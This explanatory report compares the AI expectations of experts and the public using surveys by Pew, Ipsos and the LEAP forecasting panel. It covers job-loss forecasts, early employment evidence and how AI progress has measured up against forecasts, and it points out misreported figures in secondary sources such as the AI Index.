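The experts were optimistic even though, on five of the seven subjects, more than half of them were highly concerned. They worried about the same misuses and errors as the public, and one expert Pew interviewed said the main problem was the ability to produce misinformation "at a way larger scale". The two groups differed over job losses and human connection. AI's effects on those would come from its working as intended, whereas inaccurate answers and biased decisions are faults that engineers can hope to fix.

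Across the ten areas, experts are most hopeful where AI could help people with a task, such as making a diagnosis or doing office work. They are least hopeful about elections and the news, which depend on people being able to trust what they read.

### Comparing the same questions

With so many questions, it is easy to compare answers to different ones. The Next Web, for example, paired the 10% of Americans who were mainly excited with the 56% of experts who expected a positive effect on the country, which implied a 46-point gap that no survey found.

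Its article also describes the experts as having been surveyed "for the same report", although the two numbers come from different surveys. The 2024 surveys provide a proper partner for each figure:

| Question, asked in 2024 | Experts | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% | 36 |
| Positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% | 39 |

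The mismatched pair exaggerates the gap by 7 to 10 points. It also makes the two groups look more opposed than they are, because 38% of each group chose the middle answer to the excitement question. Fewer than half of the experts were mainly excited about AI, which readers would struggle to guess from a headline figure of 56% for expert optimism.

### Whether anyone has repeated the survey

Pew does not appear to have surveyed AI experts in this way again. Its later AI surveys reported in the news have covered the public, including one of 5,119 adults in February 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

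Other projects have surveyed experts since 2024. The LEAP panel asks for numerical forecasts, and Elon University's researchers collected expert views on human abilities. Neither used Pew's questions or its list of conferences, so their results cannot update Pew's figures of 73% and 56%.

Newer data exist only for the public's side of the gap. In Pew's 2026 surveys, US adults were about as likely as in 2024 to be mainly excited about AI or to expect it to have a positive impact.

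The experts' views may have changed more than the public's since the survey, in either direction. The experts answered less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, and four in ten of them were students who have since been entering the job market. A headline such as "73% of experts are positive" describes expert opinion in October 2024, and the size of the gap in 2026 is unknown.

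## The number of jobs: what each group expects and what has happened

Pew Research Center found that 73% of AI experts and 23% of the public were positive about AI's effect on how people do their jobs, a gap of 50 points. It asked separately whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and the gap on that question was 25 points.

| AI's effect on the number of US jobs | Experts | Public |
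|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Not much difference | 33% | 14% |
| More jobs | 19% | 5% |
| Not sure | 10% | 16% |

The experts were less pessimistic than the public, but twice as many of them expected fewer jobs as expected more. Leaving out people who were unsure widens the gap between the two groups to 34 points, with 77% of the public and 43% of the experts expecting fewer jobs. On the question of how people do their jobs, leaving out those who were unsure slightly narrows the gap.

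### Better work and fewer jobs

Expecting AI to improve how people work is consistent with expecting it to reduce the number of jobs. Imagine an insurance company with 100 claims clerks. AI takes over the dullest part of their work, so each clerk handles 25% more claims and enjoys the job more. If the number of claims grows by 10%, the company needs only 88 clerks (100 × 1.10 ÷ 1.25), so 12 jobs disappear even though the work has improved. If cheaper processing lets the company cut its prices and claims grow by 40%, it needs 112 clerks instead.

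AI's effect on the number of jobs depends on whether demand grows faster than output per worker. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard economic models give no definite prediction for the short-run effect of rapid technological change on employment and predict no long-run effect.

Among the experts Pew surveyed, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs and 39% expected it to lead to fewer jobs, so at least 12% expected both. Among the public, 64% expected fewer jobs and 36% expected a negative effect on how people do them, so at least 28% expected job losses without expecting a negative effect on how people work. Pew put the question about how people do their jobs to about half of each sample, so both minimums assume that those halves were typical.

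Although 39% of experts expected fewer jobs, only 25% were extremely or very concerned about job losses, so at least 14% expected fewer jobs without being that concerned. The gap was smaller among the public, with 64% expecting fewer jobs and 56% extremely or very concerned. Pew's survey does not show whether the experts who expected fewer jobs but were less concerned thought the losses would be small, or large but manageable for society.

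### Which jobs

Pew also asked about ten occupations, and experts and the public gave similar answers on five of them. Both groups were most likely to expect fewer jobs for cashiers, at 73% each. For journalists, 59% of experts and 60% of the public expected fewer jobs. The shares were 48% and 50% for software engineers, and 27% and 29% for mental health therapists. The gap was a little wider for factory workers, at 60% and 67%.

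The other five occupations divided them more:

| Expect fewer jobs for | Experts | Public | Experts minus public, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 62% | 33% | 29 |
| Lawyers | 38% | 23% | 15 |
| Musicians | 35% | 45% | −10 |
| Medical doctors | 18% | 28% | −10 |
| Teachers | 31% | 43% | −12 |

The result for truck drivers fits the experts' much higher opinion of how well AI already drives.

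The public was more worried than the experts about job losses among teachers and doctors, but most people did not expect them. 43% of the public expected fewer jobs for teachers, and 28% expected fewer for doctors. Stanford HAI obscures this when it writes that the public "believes AI will lead to fewer jobs for teachers and medical doctors".

Averaged over the ten occupations, about 45% of both the experts and the public expected fewer jobs, yet the two groups were 25 points apart on the total number of jobs. This may be because more of the experts expect other work to replace what AI takes over, but Pew did not ask about that, and the ten occupations are a small part of the labor market. Between 13% and 26% of the public was unsure, depending on the occupation, which lowers the share of the public expecting fewer jobs.

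### Other countries, and a chart in the wrong place

In Ipsos's AI Monitor of spring 2025, 11% of respondents thought it very likely that AI would replace their current job within five years. About a quarter thought it somewhat likely and 56% thought it unlikely. Twice as many (22%) thought it very likely that AI would change how they do their job. The figures were almost the same in 2024.

The 11% is consistent with the 64% of Americans who expect fewer jobs. If AI eliminated one job in 20, those who predicted fewer jobs would be right, even though 95% of workers would keep theirs. People in North America and Europe were also more hopeful about their own jobs than about the job market. In the United States, 33% expected AI to make their job better, compared with an average of 40% across all countries.

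Stanford HAI also reports that 67% of respondents in the United States and 68% in Canada expected AI to "eliminate jobs and disrupt industries". In the April file, however, the accompanying chart is for a different question, about whether it is more important to advance science and medicine through AI or to protect industries through regulation. It shows 53% and 44% for the United States, and its only 67% bars are for people in Poland and Japan who put scientific advances first. The same chart appears again later in the chapter, next to the text it belongs to.

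#### Where the 67% comes from

The figure comes from the survey that Ipsos ran for Google. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries between 22 September and 10 October 2025 and published the results on 15 January 2026. The American respondents came from a probability panel, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. In the other countries, Ipsos used opt-in panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people while they are browsing the web.

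The full results from Ipsos (2026) include the wording. Respondents chose between two statements about AI in the workplace:

- It will "create new jobs and new ways of working, ultimately helping workers".
- It will "eliminate jobs and disrupt industries, ultimately hurting workers".

Across the 21 countries, opinion split 50% to 50%. In the United States, 29% chose the first statement and 67% the second. Nigerians (73%) and Japanese (69%) were the most likely to expect new jobs. Japan's result is surprising because fewer than half of Japanese respondents in the AI Monitor were excited about AI.

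Each statement combines a prediction about jobs with a judgment about workers' welfare. People who expect fewer but better jobs, or little change, have no suitable answer. Pew offered "not much difference" and "not sure", and only 5% of Americans predicted more jobs. In the survey without those options, 29% chose the statement about new jobs, while the pessimistic share was about the same in both surveys (64% and 67%). The surveys were a year apart and only Pew's set a time horizon, but the missing options probably explain much of the apparent optimism.

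Other answers in the Google survey are also reasons for caution about the 67%. When Ipsos asked which groups were likely to benefit from AI, 51% of Americans said workers were. So at least 18% must have called workers likely to benefit and also chosen the statement that ends in "ultimately hurting workers". When Ipsos asked what people would do in the next five years because of AI, only 14% of Americans answered that they would have to find an entirely new industry or role.

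Stanford HAI corrected the chart in a later version of its full report, from June 2026 or after, which shows 29% and 67% for the United States. The chart's labels still leave out the endings about helping and hurting workers, so readers cannot tell that the question was about more than the number of jobs.

Ipsos iSay's *Is Your Boss an Algorithm?* (2026) reports a different 67%, the share of workers who expect AI to cause widespread job losses in their country in 2026. This figure comes from Ipsos's yearly survey of predictions, which covers many countries, and applies only to the year ahead. Pew's 37-country survey also found that more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth.

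### What economists forecast

Few of the experts in Pew's survey specialized in labor markets. Karger and colleagues, a team from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, asked people who do study the economy. They surveyed five groups:

- academic economists, including some who publish on AI and faculty at the top 100 economics departments
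- employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI models
- AI policy researchers at American think tanks and research institutions
- "superforecasters", people with a proven record of unusually accurate predictions
- members of the general public

Respondents first forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, taking everything they expected into account. They then read three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030, gave the probability of each, and repeated their forecasts assuming each one came true. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go wherever human drivers can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including all the work of paralegals, clerical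 workers and customer service agents. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person.

The main measure of employment was the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62% at the time of the study. It measures the number of jobs imperfectly, because people who lose their job and look for another still count as participating.

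The median respondent in every group, including the public, expected labor force participation to fall only slightly, by as much as an aging population would cause anyway. The median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year in every group, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term. Respondents forecast these small changes without expecting AI to stall, and the average economist gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress.

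Under the rapid scenario, the experts expected participation to fall seven points to 55% by 2050 and attributed about half of the fall to AI. That half is 3.5% of the adult population, or around 10 million jobs. They also expected annual growth of around 4% (3.5% among the economists alone), and the economists expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth by 2050. Karger and colleagues point out that these large changes have precedents. Participation was also low before women entered the workforce in large numbers.

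#### Where the forecasters disagree

Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within each group than between the groups. They also found that the experts' disagreement came more from differing views on what very capable AI would do to the economy than from differing views on how fast AI will improve.

A person's overall forecast should equal the average of her forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an economist gives the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and expects participation of 60%, 59% and 55%. Her overall forecast is 58.6%. If a colleague agrees with her except that he expects participation of 45% in the rapid scenario, his overall forecast is 56.6%. If another colleague shares her three forecasts but gives the scenarios probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, his overall forecast is 57.7%. In this example, the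 disagreement about the economy changes the overall forecast about twice as much as the disagreement about the technology. Two people can therefore agree about what AI will be able to do and still give Pew opposite answers about jobs.

The public's median forecast was very close to the economists', despite the 25-point gap in Pew's survey. Part of the reason may be that "fewer jobs" covers any loss, however small. Someone who expects AI to lower participation by one point would choose that answer, and so would someone who expects mass unemployment. This is a guess, because the two studies asked different people different questions.

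The economists and the public differed more clearly on what to do. Among the economists, 72% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, but only 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a government job guarantee. The public supported all three.

The study appeared in March 2026, and AI has advanced quickly since. Respondents might now consider the rapid scenario more likely.

### What has happened to employment

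The best-known evidence so far comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which follows employment up to June 2026 using the payroll company ADP's records of millions of American workers. The paper found no evidence that AI had displaced workers across the economy as a whole. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

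The gap grew from 13% in the first version of the study, from August 2025, to 16% in the November 2025 version. In the November version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) adjusted for shocks that hit a whole company, so that a firm cutting all kinds of staff would not count as an effect of AI. The gap remained when they left out technology companies. It was concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than assisting people, and it showed up much more in the number of workers than in their pay.

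The 19% is a gap between young workers' employment in exposed occupations and in other occupations. It does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs, or that there are fewer jobs in total. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and ten move from the first group to the second. Employment in exposed occupations is then 90, which is 18% below the 110 in the others, although all 200 people still have jobs. The real gap probably reflects both people who found other work and people who found none.

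A similar figure in the AI Index measures something else. Stanford HAI reports that employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024. That is a drop in the actual number of workers in one occupation. (It probably comes from the same payroll data. Brynjolfsson sits on the Index's steering committee.)

#### Whether AI is the cause

Studies of this kind rely on exposure scores. Researchers rate how much AI could affect each occupation and then compare the ratings with employment records, according to Brookings, an American think tank. The scores do not show whether a particular employer uses AI, so anything else that hurts the same occupations can look like an effect of AI.

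Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), whose results Karger and colleagues summarize, tested this more directly in Denmark. They found similar declines for young workers, but the declines were not strongly linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted generative AI. This is a serious objection to attributing the American gap to AI alone. Karger and colleagues also cite Davis (2026), who found that employment in highly exposed sectors lagged behind the rest of the economy after late 2022 but that wages did not fall.

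Other evidence suggests that AI has played a role. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, studies found that employers in the United States and Britain had hired fewer young people for work exposed to AI since 2022.

An effect is harder to find across the whole workforce. Gimbel and colleagues (2025), in a study that Karger and colleagues cite, found that the mix of occupations, sorted by exposure to AI, had stayed broadly stable. Employment could still have declined among the youngest workers in some occupations by too little to show up in that mix.

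The ADP data and the studies of hiring both suggest that the people affected are young and at the start of their careers. When employers hire fewer of them, a survey question about whether AI will replace "your current job", like the AI Monitor's, does not measure the loss, because these people do not have the job yet. This may be one reason young adults have become more worried about AI while few workers expect it to replace them.

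### What a few years can show about the next 20

Pew's respondents were predicting what would happen by 2044, and the ADP data end in June 2026, less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. The data rule out a large and sudden loss of jobs across the American economy by June 2026. This does not support or contradict either group's predictions, because Pew did not ask when the losses would come.

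Even the decline that economists forecast under rapid progress might be hard to notice in its early years. If AI steadily lowers participation by 3.5 points by 2050, the drop is about 0.15 points a year, which ordinary fluctuations in the economy could easily hide. But the decline may not be steady, and the losses could come late and all at once.

The comparison between exposed and less exposed occupations has another limit, which more years of data will not remove. It measures only the difference between the two groups, so it misses any effect that AI has on both equally. If AI makes the whole economy grow faster and employers everywhere hire more people, the comparison will not show those extra jobs. It will also miss job losses that spread evenly, for instance because unemployed office workers spend less in shops and restaurants.

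By 2044 it may still be unclear who was right. Suppose the United States has 160 million jobs today and 170 million in 2044, but would have had 180 million without AI. AI would then have led to 10 million fewer jobs, even though the total had grown. To settle this, economists would have to estimate how many jobs there would have been without AI, and they already disagree about that estimate for the past four years.

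## Forecasts of AI progress: experts, the public and the results so far

The Forecasting Research Institute asks LEAP, its panel of experts and members of the public, questions that are easier to settle than Pew's about jobs, such as what percentage of US work hours generative AI will assist at the end of 2030. The institute started the panel in June 2025 and surveys it about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the results of the first three surveys, or "waves", which supply the LEAP figures in the AI Index.

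A forecast describes what someone expects to happen with AI, not whether they think it is good. Someone who expects 30% of adults to talk to an AI companion every day may look forward to this or dread it. When the researchers write that experts expect "faster progress", they mean that experts give higher numbers for what AI can do, how much people use it or how large its effects are. This includes AI's share of electricity use, which few people would call a benefit.

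### Who makes the forecasts

The researchers compiled lists of about 4,000 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff of AI companies and researchers at think tanks. Of these, 280 took part, and others joined on a colleague's recommendation. In all, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves: 119 in AI policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. About half had more than ten years of experience in their field.

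People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about the dangers of AI, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who answered. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and the results hardly changed.

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, most of whom ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The roughly 1,400 members of the public mostly came from the institute's earlier online studies, where they had stood out for their effort. The researchers weighted their answers too, but weighting cannot correct for their putting more effort into surveys than most people do. Members of the public spent a median of 29 minutes on each LEAP survey, compared with 44 minutes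 for experts and 90 for superforecasters.

The second wave ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered it. About 4% fewer people answered the third wave.

### What a forecast looks like

For most quantities, respondents give three numbers. For the share of work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030, the median expert's numbers were 9%, 18% and 28%. A forecaster who gives these numbers thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the share will be below 9%, an even chance that it will be above 18%, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 28%. For yes-or-no questions, respondents give a probability.

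In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster explains his reasoning about driverless taxis. LEAP put driverless taxis' share of US ride-hailing trips at 0.27% in late 2024. He expected that share to double every year, so he forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030.

The researchers decide in advance which data will settle each question. If no suitable data exist when the time comes, the panel may estimate the true value itself. The most accurate forecasters win prizes, under scoring rules that reward people for reporting what they really believe. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means yes and 0 means no, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 20% chance to an event that then happened scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and someone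 who gave it 50% scores 0.25.

### Experts usually expect faster progress

| Forecast | Starting point shown to respondents | Experts (median) | Public (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, end of 2030 | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Best score on the FrontierMath test, end of 2025 | 19% | 31% | 27% |
| The same, end of 2027 | 19% | 55% | 38% |
| The same, end of 2030 | 19% | 75% | 50% |
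| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2027 | 0.27% | 7% | 5% |
| The same, 2030 | 0.27% | 20% | 12% |
| US adults using AI for companionship daily, end of 2040 | 6% | 30% | 20% |
| AI's share of US electricity use, 2030 | 1% | 7% | Slightly higher |
| Chance that AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2030 | None solved by AI | 20% | Slightly higher |

(For the last two rows, LEAP describes the groups' forecasts as similar, while Stanford HAI reports that the public's were higher.)

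Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the experts expected generative AI to assist 9% of work hours or less in 2030, which is less than the typical member of the public expected. Another quarter expected 30% or more.

Experts' forecasts differed little by field. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and found a statistically significant difference in 7.8% of them, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But in Pew's survey, experts at companies were more hopeful than those at universities. The two results are compatible because people can agree about how fast AI will improve and disagree about whether that is good.

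Most of the experts were much more cautious than the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in January 2025 that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

#### AI companions

Experts expected the share of US adults who use AI for companionship at least once a day to reach 10% by the end of 2027, 15% by the end of 2030 and 30% in 2040. The starting point of 6% comes from a July 2025 poll by the AP-NORC Center, in which 16% of adults had ever used AI this way. The poll did not define companionship, but Stanford HAI defines it as a relationship with a system designed for ongoing emotional and social support, so a person who chats with ChatGPT when lonely could count towards LEAP's forecast without meeting HAI's definition.

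We also can't infer much from the forecast about whether people want AI companionship. In Ipsos's 21-country survey for Google, 52% of respondents were at least somewhat excited about using AI for companionship, but 36% of Americans were not excited at all.

### What the 68 forecasts are

Stanford HAI writes that experts "consistently predicted much faster AI progress than the public" across 68 forecasts. These come from only 14 questions, because Murphy and colleagues counted each date and each of the three numbers separately. For example, the question about driverless rides has two dates, so it accounts for six forecasts, and a question about AI-discovered drugs has three dates, so it accounts for nine.

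The public's forecasts were lower than the experts' in 71% of the 68 cases (about 48), higher in 21% (about 14) and statistically indistinguishable in 9% (about 6). Stanford HAI misreads the 71% as the share of cases "when they diverge" in which the public expects slower progress, but it is the share of all 68. The two groups diverged in about 62 cases, and the public's forecast was lower in about 77% of those.

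The public expected more progress than experts did in 14 of the forecasts, or a fifth, so "consistently" is too strong. Four of those 14 come from the question about drugs. For 2027, the public expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 2.5% of the sales of newly approved drugs, and experts expected 1.6%. For 2040, the public expected 15% and experts expected 25%. Experts may have known better how long clinical trials take.

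HAI also reports that experts are "16% more likely than the public to predict faster progress". The 16 is the difference between two percentages. If experts were paired at random with members of the public and there were no ties, the expert would predict faster progress in 58% of the pairs and slower progress in 42%. The two groups' forecasts therefore overlap heavily, and it is hard to predict someone's forecast from knowing that they are an expert.

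### The 80% misprint

In the highlights of its public opinion chapter, Stanford HAI wrote that experts expected generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, compared with the public's 10%. The 80% is a misprint. LEAP's median forecast for experts is 18%, which makes the gap 8 points instead of 70. Even the highest tenth of expert forecasts started at a little over 40%.

The body of the chapter has the correct figure for 2030 but the wrong one for 2027. It gives the experts' forecast as 18% in 2027, "rising to 18% in 2030". LEAP's median for 2027 is 8%. HAI has since corrected the 80% in the web version of the highlights.

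### A predicted vote reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute made a subtler mistake. In the first wave, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, similar to the scenarios in Karger and colleagues' study of economists. The institute then reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%.

The survey instead asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The blogger titotal explains the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, after another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the problem.

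Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognize it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best forecast of the share choosing "rapid" is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%, more than twice the probability she gives to rapid progress. Someone who gives rapid progress a 22.5% chance and expects every panelist to be right would submit the same number.

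Some respondents probably misread the question too. At least one superforecaster admitted he had, and the scenarios filled more than three pages. As a result, nobody can tell how many answers are predicted votes and how many are probabilities.

The institute corrected the wording, and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, defended asking about the panel's vote on the grounds that the result can be scored. He also replied that each of the paper's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the rest of the results stood.

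The error affects one of 18 questions, but that question appears in the AI Index's chart of expert and public forecasts and is one of the 14 behind the 68 forecasts. It is also one of the few on which the public gave a higher number than the experts, 26% compared with 23%. The public may expect faster progress than the experts do, or more of the public may have misunderstood the question.

Bouchard's further objection, which new wording cannot fix, was that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less progress than that had no scenario to choose, and reading such an ambitious "slow" scenario may have raised their answers.

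### The results so far

#### A Millennium Prize problem

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Only one had been solved when LEAP asked about them. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

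The experts' forecast of 20% for 2030 would score 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecaster who answered 50%. The public gave AI a higher chance and so did better, but this is weak evidence of better judgment, since it concerns one event and the two groups' forecasts were close. Among the public, people with worse records in earlier forecasting studies tended to expect faster progress on this question, though the correlation was weak.

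According to LEAP, many forecasters who gave high chances cited, in their written explanations, a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They were right about the problem but wrong about the company. Many who gave low chances doubted that current kinds of AI could produce the new ideas such problems require.

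LEAP's official result may take longer. The question resolves to "yes" only if the Clay Institute reports that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, which led many forecasters to treat a "yes" by 2027 or even 2030 as nearly impossible. LEAP doesn't require a prize, but if the institute reports nothing until the two years are up, a solution from September 2026 will miss the 2027 deadline and count towards the 2030 forecast.

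#### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that take experts hours or days to solve. LEAP's question covers Tiers 1 to 3 of the test, as they stood in April 2025, and excludes the harder Tier 4. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, supplies the official scores.

The first deadline was 1 January 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (December 2025) gives a score of 40.3% on these tiers, well above the median forecasts of experts (31%) and the public (27%). When a forecast has three numbers, the penalty on each is its distance from the result multiplied by a factor. For the low, middle and high numbers, the factors are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 if the result is above the number, and 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 if it is below.

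| | Low, middle and high numbers | Total penalty if the result is 40.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 23.3%, 31%, 41.3% | 9.2 |
| Median member of the public | 20%, 27%, 35% | 15.7 |

The experts did better on this question, mainly because they had allowed for a high score.

Both groups' later forecasts now look far too low. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Tier 4 doesn't count for LEAP's question, but a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems very probably solves more than 90% of the easier ones. If so, AI passed the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030 (75%) more than four years early. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected a score of 90% or more by that date.

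This fits the results of a forecasting tournament held before the release of ChatGPT. Murphy and colleagues note that its experts and superforecasters both significantly underestimated AI progress up to 2025.

This does not mean that the panel's other forecasts are too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out, about a different survey, that people can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far away, because they doubt that the tests measure what matters.

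#### Work hours

LEAP will resolve its question about work hours using future estimates from the economists who run the Real-Time Population Survey, taking the midpoint if they give a range. The St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) puts the share of work hours spent using generative AI at 4.1% in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025.

If the share kept rising at that pace, about 2.1 points a year, it would reach roughly 11% at the end of 2027 and 17% at the end of 2030. The experts' forecast of 8% for 2027 would be too low, and their 18% for 2030 would be about right. The share would reach the public's 2030 forecast of 10% three years early. But two estimates are weak evidence of a trend, and both rely on workers' own reports of how much they use AI.

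Both groups also started from a figure that was too low. The survey showed them a share of 2% for 2024, from an early version of the economists' study, and the economists later doubled that figure. The median expert's forecast was a ninefold increase over the original figure, but a little over a fourfold increase over the revised one. Experts and the public might well have given higher forecasts if they had seen the revised figure.

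#### Driverless rides

The experts look too optimistic here. Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Murphy and colleagues estimated that there were about 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day in the US in 2024, or 95 million a week. If that total has not changed, Waymo's share is a little over 0.5%.

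LEAP based its starting figure on Waymo's 250,000 weekly rides in April 2025, so Waymo took roughly a year and a half to double that number. At that rate, its share would be below 1% at the end of 2027. The median forecasts for that year were 7% from experts, 5% from the public and 2% from superforecasters. Rides from other companies will also count, and Tesla could add many, but the superforecasters are likely to come closest.

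The group that expected the fastest progress has not always been the most accurate so far. AI progress has exceeded everyone's forecasts in mathematics, where a better model is enough to raise the score. Expanding driverless taxi services also requires cars, permits and new cities, and the experts' faster forecasts are proving less accurate in that area.

### How forecasts moved in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the eighth wave of its survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, before the year's big results in mathematics. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers, including those to the first question repeated from 2025. That question was how large AI's impact will be by 2040, measured on the "technological Richter scale" devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 is one of the century,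 such as electricity, and Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts the most and nearly caught up with the experts, while the public's forecasts hardly changed. These averages combine increases and decreases. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

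The panel also forecast when AI would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as a commercial system that outperforms nearly all professionals at almost all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected it by 2050. Superforecasters expected it by 2047. This time the survey asked for the probability of a majority rather than a share of the vote, so the 80% is a probability, but it still depends on beliefs about the panel as well as beliefs about AI.

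One forecast from this wave was tested early. METR, a research organization, measures AI models by how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks they can complete. When the survey opened, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's year-end forecast.

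#### An opinion question in a forecasting survey

The eighth wave also included a question, similar to one Pew asked in 2024, about whether AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive.

| Expect a positive impact on the United States | Experts | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2024 | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | 57.5% | 42% | 15.5 |

The two surveys chose their experts in very different ways, yet only the public's answers differ much between them. Opinion among the general American public has hardly improved since 2024, so the difference probably comes from who LEAP's public participants are, and perhaps from the answer options. People who regularly take long online surveys about the future may like technology more than most. If they also expect more of it, LEAP understates the gap between the experts' forecasts and those of ordinary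 Americans.

LEAP's experts and public agreed on some subjects. For example, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. But 72.7% of experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public.

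## Trust in governments to regulate AI

How people feel about faster AI progress may depend partly on whether they trust anyone to control it. In the spring 2025 AI Monitor, 31% of Americans agreed that they trust their government "to regulate AI responsibly", which Stanford HAI highlights as the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average across 30 countries was 54%, and Singapore had the highest share, at 81%.

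That is correct, but Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%) were so close that sampling error could have changed the order. Slightly more people disagreed with the statement in Hungary (59%) than in the United States (58%). Ipsos added the statement in 2025, so it has no earlier figures to show whether trust had fallen.

### Why Pew found more trust than Ipsos

Pew Research Center asked Americans a similar question while Ipsos was still collecting answers, and got a noticeably different result. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) gives the details of the American survey, and Axios lists the answer options.

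| | Ipsos | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 21 March to 4 April 2025 | 24 to 30 March 2025 |
| Whom people might trust | The government | The United States |
| To do what | Regulate AI "responsibly" | Regulate AI "effectively" |
| Answers | Agree or disagree | "A lot of", "some", "not too much" or "no" trust |
| Respondents | Online panel, under 75 | Random-sample panel, all adults |
| Trust | 31% | 44% |
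| Do not trust | 58% | 47% |
| Neither | 11% | 9% |

The dates overlap, so events cannot explain the 13-point difference. Nor can undecided people, since both surveys had about the same share of them.

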